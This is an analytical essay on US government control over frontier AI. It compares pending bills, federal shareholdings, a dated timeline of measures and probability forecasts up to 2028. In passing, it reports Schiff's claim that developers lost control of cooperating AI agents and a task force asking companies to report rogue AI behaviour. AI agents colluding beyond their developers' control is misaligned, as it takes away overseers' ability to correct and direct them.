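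By early December three more demanding bills were on the table. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared them.

| | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, House | Adam Schiff, Senate | Lori Trahan, House |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
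| Condition for release | Models must meet federal safety standards | Developer needs approval first | No binding federal standards |
| Power to block a dangerous model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place. The MONITOR Act would establish an explicit licensing system, which Hashim and colleagues describe as formalising what the administration already does. The FRONTIER Act would be the least demanding for developers.

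The SAFE AI Act goes furthest of the bills. It would let officials test a model before its developer used it internally, and would make developers liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed others. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could also make companies limit how fast their models' abilities grow, or limit the computing power and other inputs that go into them. It could require enough human supervision of AI research to prevent full automation. None of the other bills would give the government these powers over the pace of development.

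Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, but the commerce secretary would gain an emergency power to halt models almost at once. Detailed limits on that power would come later, and people who fear a ratchet worry about this order.

None of the three bills is close to passing. Maloy is the only Republican backing any of them, and Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original FRONTIER Act, has not formally joined the revised version. The bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends. Democrats will control the next Congress, so sponsors will probably reintroduce the bills there with more support, but Trump could still veto them.

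Conner wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Such a law would end some of the secrecy he criticises. It could strengthen the government's legal power over releases while making that power harder to use against a particular company for political reasons. An index of control that recorded only whether a power existed would not show the second effect.

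### Federal shares in companies

The government has also become a part-owner of companies that matter to AI. In August 2025 it agreed to take about 9.9 per cent of Intel, the American chipmaker, for $8.9 billion, or $20.47 a share. The money came from grants that Congress had already funded, mostly to support chip manufacturing. Intel had expected to receive it without giving up shares.

The government's stake in Intel gives it little power to manage the company. The government has no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It also received warrants for another 5 per cent, which it can exercise only if Intel stops owning a majority of its chip factories. That condition comes closest to control, because it makes selling the factories more expensive for Intel's other shareholders.

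Intel makes chips and does not develop frontier models. A federal stake in OpenAI would give the government a share in a company that does, but it has only been reported as a proposal and should not be counted alongside Intel. An earlier idea, federal help with OpenAI's borrowing, did not reach the proposal stage. In November 2025 the company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a government guarantee could make it cheaper to finance chips. She withdrew the remark within a day, and Altman wrote that OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centres.

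If the government did buy a stake in a frontier developer while also deciding whether to delay that company's releases, it would have a conflict of interest like the Atomic Energy Commission's. Owning shares would give it a further reason to favour the company over competitors, or to clear a profitable model too early. The Nvidia revenue-sharing deal already creates a milder form of this conflict.

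Ownership of this kind can end. The government took a majority stake in General Motors in 2009 and sold its last shares in December 2013. But it had bought the stake to rescue a bankrupt company and always intended to sell. Officials justified the Intel stake by the strategic importance of chips, so they have no obvious point at which to sell.

### Each step, by date

In this list, "up" means more federal influence over AI developers, suppliers or model releases, and "down" means less, whether or not the step had legal force. The list leaves out the chip export rules and bills that have not passed.

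| Date | Step | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden requires developers to report large training runs | Up |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes the order that contained the duty | Down |
| 22 August 2025 | The government agrees to take about 9.9 per cent of Intel | Up |
| 27 February 2026 | Trump tells agencies to drop Anthropic, and Hegseth announces the supply chain label | Up |
| 26 March 2026 | A judge suspends Trump's instruction and one designation | Down |
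| 8 April 2026 | An appeals court leaves the other designation in force | No change |
| 2 June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 sets up voluntary review of frontier models | Up, without legal force |
| 5 June 2026 | A directive tells agencies to end contracts that limit government use of AI | Up |
| 12 June 2026 | Commerce bars foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Up |
| 26 June 2026 | Selected American organisations regain access to Mythos 5 | Down, in part |
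| 26 June 2026 | OpenAI limits the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request | Up, without legal force |
| 30 June 2026 | Commerce lifts its directive, and Fable 5 returns the next day | Down |
| 8 July 2026 | Axios reports that the administration has cleared GPT-5.6 for broad release | Down |
| Early August 2026 | Officials reportedly finish the unpublished framework | Up, terms unknown |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House accord | Up, without legal force |
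| Mid-October 2026 | The task force tells companies to report rogue behaviour | Up, without stated penalties |
| 3 December 2026 | The companies accept dates for auditors and board reviews | Up, without legal force |

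## Forecasting state control over frontier AI

Predictions about frontier AI range from a government takeover within two years to a private industry that officials should mostly leave alone. Forecasters often agree about recent events but rely on different precedents and mean different things by "control".

### Four predictions and their premises

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean a system that can make ten years of progress in AI methods in less than one. He argues that such a system would give its owner a decisive military advantage, that private companies can't protect it from Chinese spies, and that the government will take charge once officials understand this.

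Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in 2026, but so far they have responded with an 18-day ban and a voluntary review, and companies still decide what to train. Aschenbrenner's forecast could still prove right, because its deadline is two years away. A government might also understand the danger but act too late.

Other researchers expect "soft nationalization", in which officials use security rules, limits on customers, contracts and small shareholdings one after another and treat full ownership as a last resort. They argue that officials care about cyberattacks, weapons and what technology reaches China, and have little interest in running a chatbot business. These tools can protect those interests with far less legal and political difficulty than buying some of the world's most valuable companies.

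This theory describes 2026 well, but critics reply that it treats AI as an ordinary industry. A government convinced that AI would decide the next war would probably find the money and the legal authority to take over. The theory is also hard to test, because almost any new rule fits it. Its one clear prediction is that state influence grows step by step, and Trump's revocation of Biden's reporting duty and the repeal of the Diffusion Framework appear to count against it.

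Grogan argues that strategic technologies always end up under state authority, but his premise is only that governments have taken control of the *security applications* of every technology that changed the balance of power. For example, the military runs its own classified networks alongside the public internet. This premise implies that the military will insist on controlling the AI it uses, but not that it will control what companies release to the public.

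Encryption is the hardest case for his argument. He concedes that the government "ultimately lost the Crypto Wars", but says it had already established its right of access to encrypted data. The record doesn't support this. The Clipper chip was voluntary and few people bought it, and the Justice Department dropped its demand on Apple in 2016 before any higher court ruled.

Grogan's more original argument is that open-weight models strengthen the state. A government department with its own copy of the weights can run the model on a closed network and retrain it on secret data, and no company can withdraw it. He is right about the government's own use, but everyone else who downloads the weights gains the same independence, which makes it harder for the government to restrict the public's use of the model.

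Adam Thierer, writing in 2026 for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that government can and should avoid close involvement in the AI industry. He thinks officials who control an industry come to protect its existing companies, and he cites Alfred Kahn, who concluded that the only way to stop this at the Civil Aeronautics Board was to abolish the board. Thierer would deal with worries about AI through broad taxes and general regulation.

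Thierer's argument is mainly about what governments ought to do. The airline case shows that a determined official can help end price and entry rules, but airlines are still subject to federal security screening. Thierer's other evidence suggests that resistance to state control is failing. By his count, the Trump administration acquired shares or special voting rights in a dozen companies within a year. It used its rights in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

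### Published estimates

*The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* (Anderson-Samways and Delaney, 2025) contains the most careful published forecast. Six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy estimated how likely the US government is to lead the project that builds the first system able to speed up AI research tenfold, assuming an American developer builds it by 2035. To count as leading, the government has to decide when training starts and stops and also acquire the finished model.

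The average answer was 34 per cent, with an average 90 per cent confidence interval of 11 to 61 per cent. The policy experts gave 40 per cent and the forecasters 28. Participants thought the most likely form was a consortium of laboratories (14 per cent), followed by a single private contractor (9), a government laboratory (4), a company nationalised partway through (4) and a company compelled by law (3). Only 8 of the 34 points are for forms in which the government clearly owns the developer, so even people who expect a government project mostly expect it to work through private firms.

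Participants also saw a record of 35 American innovations. The government had led 78 per cent of the very expensive projects but only 23 per cent of past AI developments. A model that weighted five such categories equally gave a 59 per cent chance of government leadership. The participants barely changed their minds. Four thought the technology might arrive before a slow-moving government could organise a project, and four expected officials to prefer supporting private companies. The record covers only who first built each technology, not whether the state later gave up control.

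Other estimates are lower. Anderson-Samways and Delaney cite a 13 per cent forecast on Metaculus, a site that combines its users' predictions, for a government project building "transformative" AI. On an older Metaculus question, *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI*, the combined forecast of 69 users was a 12 per cent chance that the group would belong to a nationalised body.

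Betting markets are much less stable. In *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking*, Cappelletti and Kim (2026) reported in June that Sanders, a left-wing senator, wanted the public to own half of the big AI companies. Altman told him that he supported public shares but not at that level, and Trump spoke of a "partnership with the American public". The price of a bet that the government would take a stake in OpenAI before 2027 then rose from 18 to 64 per cent in three days, according to Prediction Hunt's *OpenAI Government Stake Hits 64% After Trump-Sanders-Altman Convergence*.

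In July, Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* that Altman had suggested a 5 per cent stake. With less than a month of 2026 left, the idea is still only a proposal. Traders seem to have taken the amount of political discussion about a stake as a sign of how soon politicians could arrange one.

### AI and the conditions for loosening

In the older cases, a control was most likely to end when someone stood to gain from its removal and security officials had stopped objecting. With AI, someone stands to gain, but security officials still object.

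Chinese companies, which are outside Washington's reach, already publish open-weight models that anyone can download. The best open-weight models are still some months behind the best closed ones, although Grogan thinks the Chinese models have caught up. This short lead limits how long officials can usefully hold a model back. If an American developer is six months ahead, a one-month review uses up a sixth of the lead, and a six-month review uses up all of it. Foreign supply is therefore a strong argument against long delays but a weak one against short checks on the newest models.

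Company lobbying over AI is less one-sided than it was over encryption, where almost all software firms wanted the export limits to end. Nvidia has pressed for looser chip rules, and lobbying helped shorten the government's early access to new models. But CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI publicly supported licensing powerful models in 2023, and Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation". Large developers can afford auditors and lawyers that smaller rivals can't, so a licensing system might protect them much as the Civil Aeronautics Board protected the established airlines.

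Fast commercial adoption works more clearly against control. When Anthropic suspended two models in June 2026, customers around the world immediately lost access. Airline passengers under the Civil Aeronautics Board had no cheap national fares, so few knew how much regulation raised prices. Banning a popular model immediately affects its users, which probably helped keep the June ban short.

Officials and courts have loosened some rules, but not consistently. A judge suspended part of the government's action against Anthropic, and the Commerce Department lifted its own directive. But the rule that repealed the Diffusion Framework also added new chip licences.

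The older controls often eased when a danger receded or officials found they could tolerate it, but the threat from AI is growing as models become more capable and incidents accumulate. Schiff says Congress should act partly because developers have lost control of cooperating AI agents. Each incident gives officials who want more control a new example and makes it riskier for others to argue for less.

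The government could rely on outside auditors, early access for its own experts or conditions in contracts instead of a power to stop releases. These substitutes are less burdensome, but nobody has tested them for long. Officials could more easily give up stronger measures if the substitutes worked well, but if an audited model caused serious harm, they would probably require a licence as well as an audit.

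### Encryption or nuclear technology

The history of encryption controls is the better guide for models that developers have already published. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, the copies work in any country, and a rule against publishing them would face the free-speech objections that Bernstein and Junger raised about source code. Encryption is also the better guide for models behind the frontier, because foreign substitutes are easy to find. As in the 1990s, controls might delay their spread for a few years.

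Nuclear technology is the better guide for the computing power that trains the largest models. Advanced chips are physical objects made by a few companies, and a training run needs thousands of them in data centres that use a great deal of electricity. Officials can count the chips and inspect the data centres, much as they track uranium. The nuclear comparison also fits military versions of models and detailed knowledge of how to use a model as a weapon, because officials have strong reasons to keep both secret.

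The Atomic Energy Act could separate reactor fuel from warheads, so Congress could let private companies own the fuel but not the warheads. The law cannot divide a frontier model on general sale in this way, because the same model can repair a company's software and attack a hospital's. Officials can still limit who uses it and what its safeguards allow.

The nuclear industry also began differently from frontier AI. The government built it and then let companies in, whereas private companies built frontier AI and the government is trying to gain influence over it. Keeping a monopoly is much easier than creating one by taking property from firms with shareholders, customers and lawyers. The nuclear record is therefore good evidence that licensing and secrecy can last, but weak evidence that the government will own AI.

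### Why recent measures ended so quickly

Biden's reporting duty lasted less than 15 months. The Trump administration stopped the Diffusion Framework four months after its publication, and the June directive lasted 18 days. By contrast, compulsory government ownership of nuclear fuel lasted 18 years, and federal control of air fares lasted 40 years.

Part of the gap comes from who made the rules. Congress wrote the older controls into statutes, so ending them took a majority in both chambers. Presidents and departments made the AI measures without Congress and could undo them the same way. Companies also lost business sooner under the AI measures. Anthropic lost its foreign customers overnight, while a satellite maker under the older controls lost orders over several years.

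The older list also leaves out brief controls, such as most First World War boards. The AI list has the opposite bias if it includes only measures that ended. The three AI measures lasted about 1.6 years in total, which implies 1.9 endings per year in force. Adding the chip licences in force since October 2022 raises the total to 5.8 years and cuts the rate to about 0.5, which is still many times the rate for the older controls.

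Only one of the three endings is clearly a lasting reduction in state control. Almost two years after Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirement, developers still have no legal duty to tell the government about large training runs. The Diffusion Framework's main rules never bound anyone, so their repeal prevented a tightening. The June directive was a swing in how the government used a power it kept, and Commerce could send a similar letter at any time.

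The underlying laws have been far more durable. The Defense Production Act dates from 1950 and the Export Control Reform Act from 2018, and Congress has repealed neither. Forecasters should expect officials to keep the powers behind particular measures, even though the measures themselves change frequently.

### Four questions for the end of 2028

Broad predictions of more or less control are hard to check, so each of the following questions will have a yes or no answer on 31 December 2028, about 2.07 years from now. The estimates are illustrative. The starting rates come from counts of past cases, but the adjustments are judgements, which readers can replace with their own.

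The adjustments multiply odds instead of percentages, so they never give a probability above 100 per cent. A 20 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 4. Evidence that doubles the odds makes them 2 to 4, which is a 33 per cent chance.

### A statutory release licence

*Will a federal statute prohibit the release of a frontier model without prior approval from a federal agency or a body the agency authorises?* The statute must be enacted by the deadline but need not yet be in force.

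The definition would cover the MONITOR Act but excludes several nearby policies. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would license the organisations that verify developers' safety work, not the models, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *frontier act section by section* (2026). Under another proposal, which the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) commented on, federal evaluators would have to test a model before release but couldn't block it, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluators missed a deadline. A power to stop a dangerous release also doesn't qualify if the developer needs no approval in advance.

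For a starting rate, one can ask how long American technologies existed before Congress required a federal licence to operate them at home.

| Technology | Starting point | Federal licence law | Years without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephones | 1877, early commercial service | 1934 | 57 |
| Aviation | 1914, first scheduled passenger service | 1926 | 12 |
| Nuclear reactors | 1942, first reactor | 1946 | 4 |
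| Private space launch | 1982, Space Services' test flight | 1984 | 2 |
| Encryption | 1977, government adopts DES | None | 49 |
| Computers | 1951, first commercial machines | None | 75 |

That makes four licensing laws in 199 years, or 2.0 per cent a year, which implies a 4 per cent chance of one over the forecast period. Telephones and computers account for two-thirds of those years. Without them, the rate is 4.5 per cent a year and the chance is 9 per cent. A starting estimate of 6 per cent lies between the two.

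Current politics justifies tripling the odds, to 16 per cent. One proposed bill would create a licence, and incidents keep the subject in the news. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors also produced a draft bill about two weeks after the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs released an outline on 19 November.

Obstacles in Congress justify cutting the odds by a third, to about 11 per cent. In 2023, Senator Blumenthal's office proposed licensing models such as GPT-4, but Congress never passed the proposal. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee in summer 2026 had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trump ruled out mandatory licensing in his June order and will hold the veto until January 2029.

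Disagreement over state law is another obstacle. The bipartisan draft that Trahan and Obernolte released in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The revised FRONTIER Act would leave stronger state laws in place, but it has no Republican sponsor. A bill that satisfies both parties on this point may have to be weaker.

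A reasonable range for the estimate is 5 to 20 per cent. It would be 8 per cent if the political climate only doubled the odds and 15 per cent if it quadrupled them. The chance that Congress gives the government some power to block a dangerous model is considerably higher, because all three current bills and the Senate negotiators' draft include such a power.

The nearest published forecast is of little help because it covers only the last 26 days of 2025. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* showed a 1 per cent chance that Congress would pass a substantive AI law before 2026.

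### Majority federal ownership of a leading lab

*Will the federal government own more than half of the shares and votes in OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's AI business, Meta's or xAI?* Warrants, minority stakes and revenue shares don't count. This test resembles the "hard" nationalisation in *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized*, a prediction-market question that runs to 2030.

The six technologies in the table above have existed for a combined 513 years. The government took over a whole industry twice in that time, telephones in 1918 and fissile material in 1946. That rate implies a 0.8 per cent chance of a takeover during the forecast period. This estimate is on the high side, because the telephone companies' shareholders kept their shares in 1918.

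The odds should be raised substantially, perhaps fivefold to about 4 per cent, because the current administration buys shares in private companies, has threatened to use emergency powers against a developer and talks openly about partnership. They should then be halved because of the cost. Anthropic's investors valued it at $380 billion in February 2026, as Grogan notes, so half of it would have cost $190 billion, about 21 times what the government paid for its Intel shares. Congress would almost certainly have to approve the money, and the companies themselves have proposed small stakes.

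The result is about 2 per cent, with a range of 1 to 5. This is compatible with the workshop's figure of 8 per cent for government laboratories and nationalised companies, because the workshop looked ahead to 2035 and assumed that a far more powerful system would exist.

A financial collapse, like that of General Motors in 2009, is a more likely route to majority state ownership than a security emergency. A developer that ran out of money while federal agencies depended on its models could expect a similar rescue, and officials might ask for control in return.

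### Export control of model weights

*Will a regulation or statute in force on 31 December 2028 require a licence to send the weights of some class of AI models abroad?* A letter to one company doesn't count, and neither does a ban on foreigners using a model online.

Since the first AI chip rules of October 2022, the government has adopted one such control, in the Diffusion Framework. Given one event in 4.2 years, Sevilla and Erdil's formula puts the chance of another by the end of 2028 at 55 per cent if the observation period was fixed in advance and 33 per cent if it was not. The lower figure is the better starting estimate, because the period was chosen with the event already known.

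The forecast halves the odds, to 20 per cent, because Commerce never enforced that control. Officials would have to find a replacement worth defending, and the new rule must still be in force on the scoring date. The forecast then raises the odds by half, to about 27 per cent, because the step would be easy. Commerce needs no new law or public comment period, and the June directive showed that it will use export powers against models. China's draft controls also weaken the argument that American companies alone would bear such limits.

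The range is wide, from 15 to 40 per cent. Most of the possible rules would probably exempt published weights, as the last one did. The RAND initiative also asked about new export controls in 2025, but its question covered chips, cloud access and weights together, so the answer could be yes without any control on weights.

### Repeal of the release review

*On 31 December 2028, will the current review of frontier models have ended, with no successor in place?* If a licence has replaced the voluntary process, the answer is no.

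Among the older controls, large loosenings happened at a rate of 6.0 per cent a year and complete endings at 1.8 per cent, or 12 and 4 per cent over the forecast period. The midpoint, 8 per cent, is the starting estimate. The review depends on an executive order and the companies' cooperation, and similar AI measures have ended far more often than statutes. It is therefore reasonable to quadruple the odds, which raises the estimate to 26 per cent.

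The estimate also depends on the deadline. Biden's reporting duty ended on the day a new president took office, and the next inauguration is on 20 January 2029, three weeks after the scoring date. Until then, the president who created the review will still be in charge of it, and new incidents are likely to make abolishing it look reckless. Halving the odds to account for this gives about 15 per cent, with a range of 8 to 25. Moving the deadline to mid-2029 would alone raise the estimate noticeably.

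The forecast would be hard to score if officials ended the review quietly, which they could do because the framework was still unpublished in October. If nobody can show that the review has ended, the answer should be no.

### Evidence that should change the estimates

| Question | Estimate (range) | Would raise it | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory release licence | 11% (5–20%) | Several Republican senators sponsor a licensing bill; Trump says he would sign one; an audited model causes serious harm | Congress passes a law based only on audits or disclosure; the next Congress reaches 2028 without a floor vote |
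| Majority federal ownership | 2% (1–5%) | A leading developer can't raise money; Congress funds share purchases; officials use the Defense Production Act to direct training | The government settles for small stakes with no votes; a court limits its use of emergency powers |
| Export control of weights | 27% (15–40%) | Thieves take an American model's weights; Commerce proposes a new threshold; allies adopt similar rules | Open-weight models match the best closed ones; a court protects the publication of weights |
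| Repeal of the release review | 15% (8–25%) | Developers stop taking part without consequences; a long delay lets a foreign rival overtake an American model | Congress writes the review into law; the review catches a dangerous model before release |

A severe incident would probably raise the first three estimates and lower the fourth, so the answers will not be independent. If they were, the chance of four noes would be 0.89 × 0.98 × 0.73 × 0.85, or 54 per cent. The chance of at least one yes would then be 46 per cent, although no single estimate is above 27 per cent.

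The forecasts can be graded with the Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, so lower is better. These estimates would score 0.027 if all four answers were no, and 0.142 if only the question on model weights came out yes. Someone who answered 50 per cent to every question would score 0.25 whatever happened. Four results are too few to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one, but they can show which adjustments were badly wrong.
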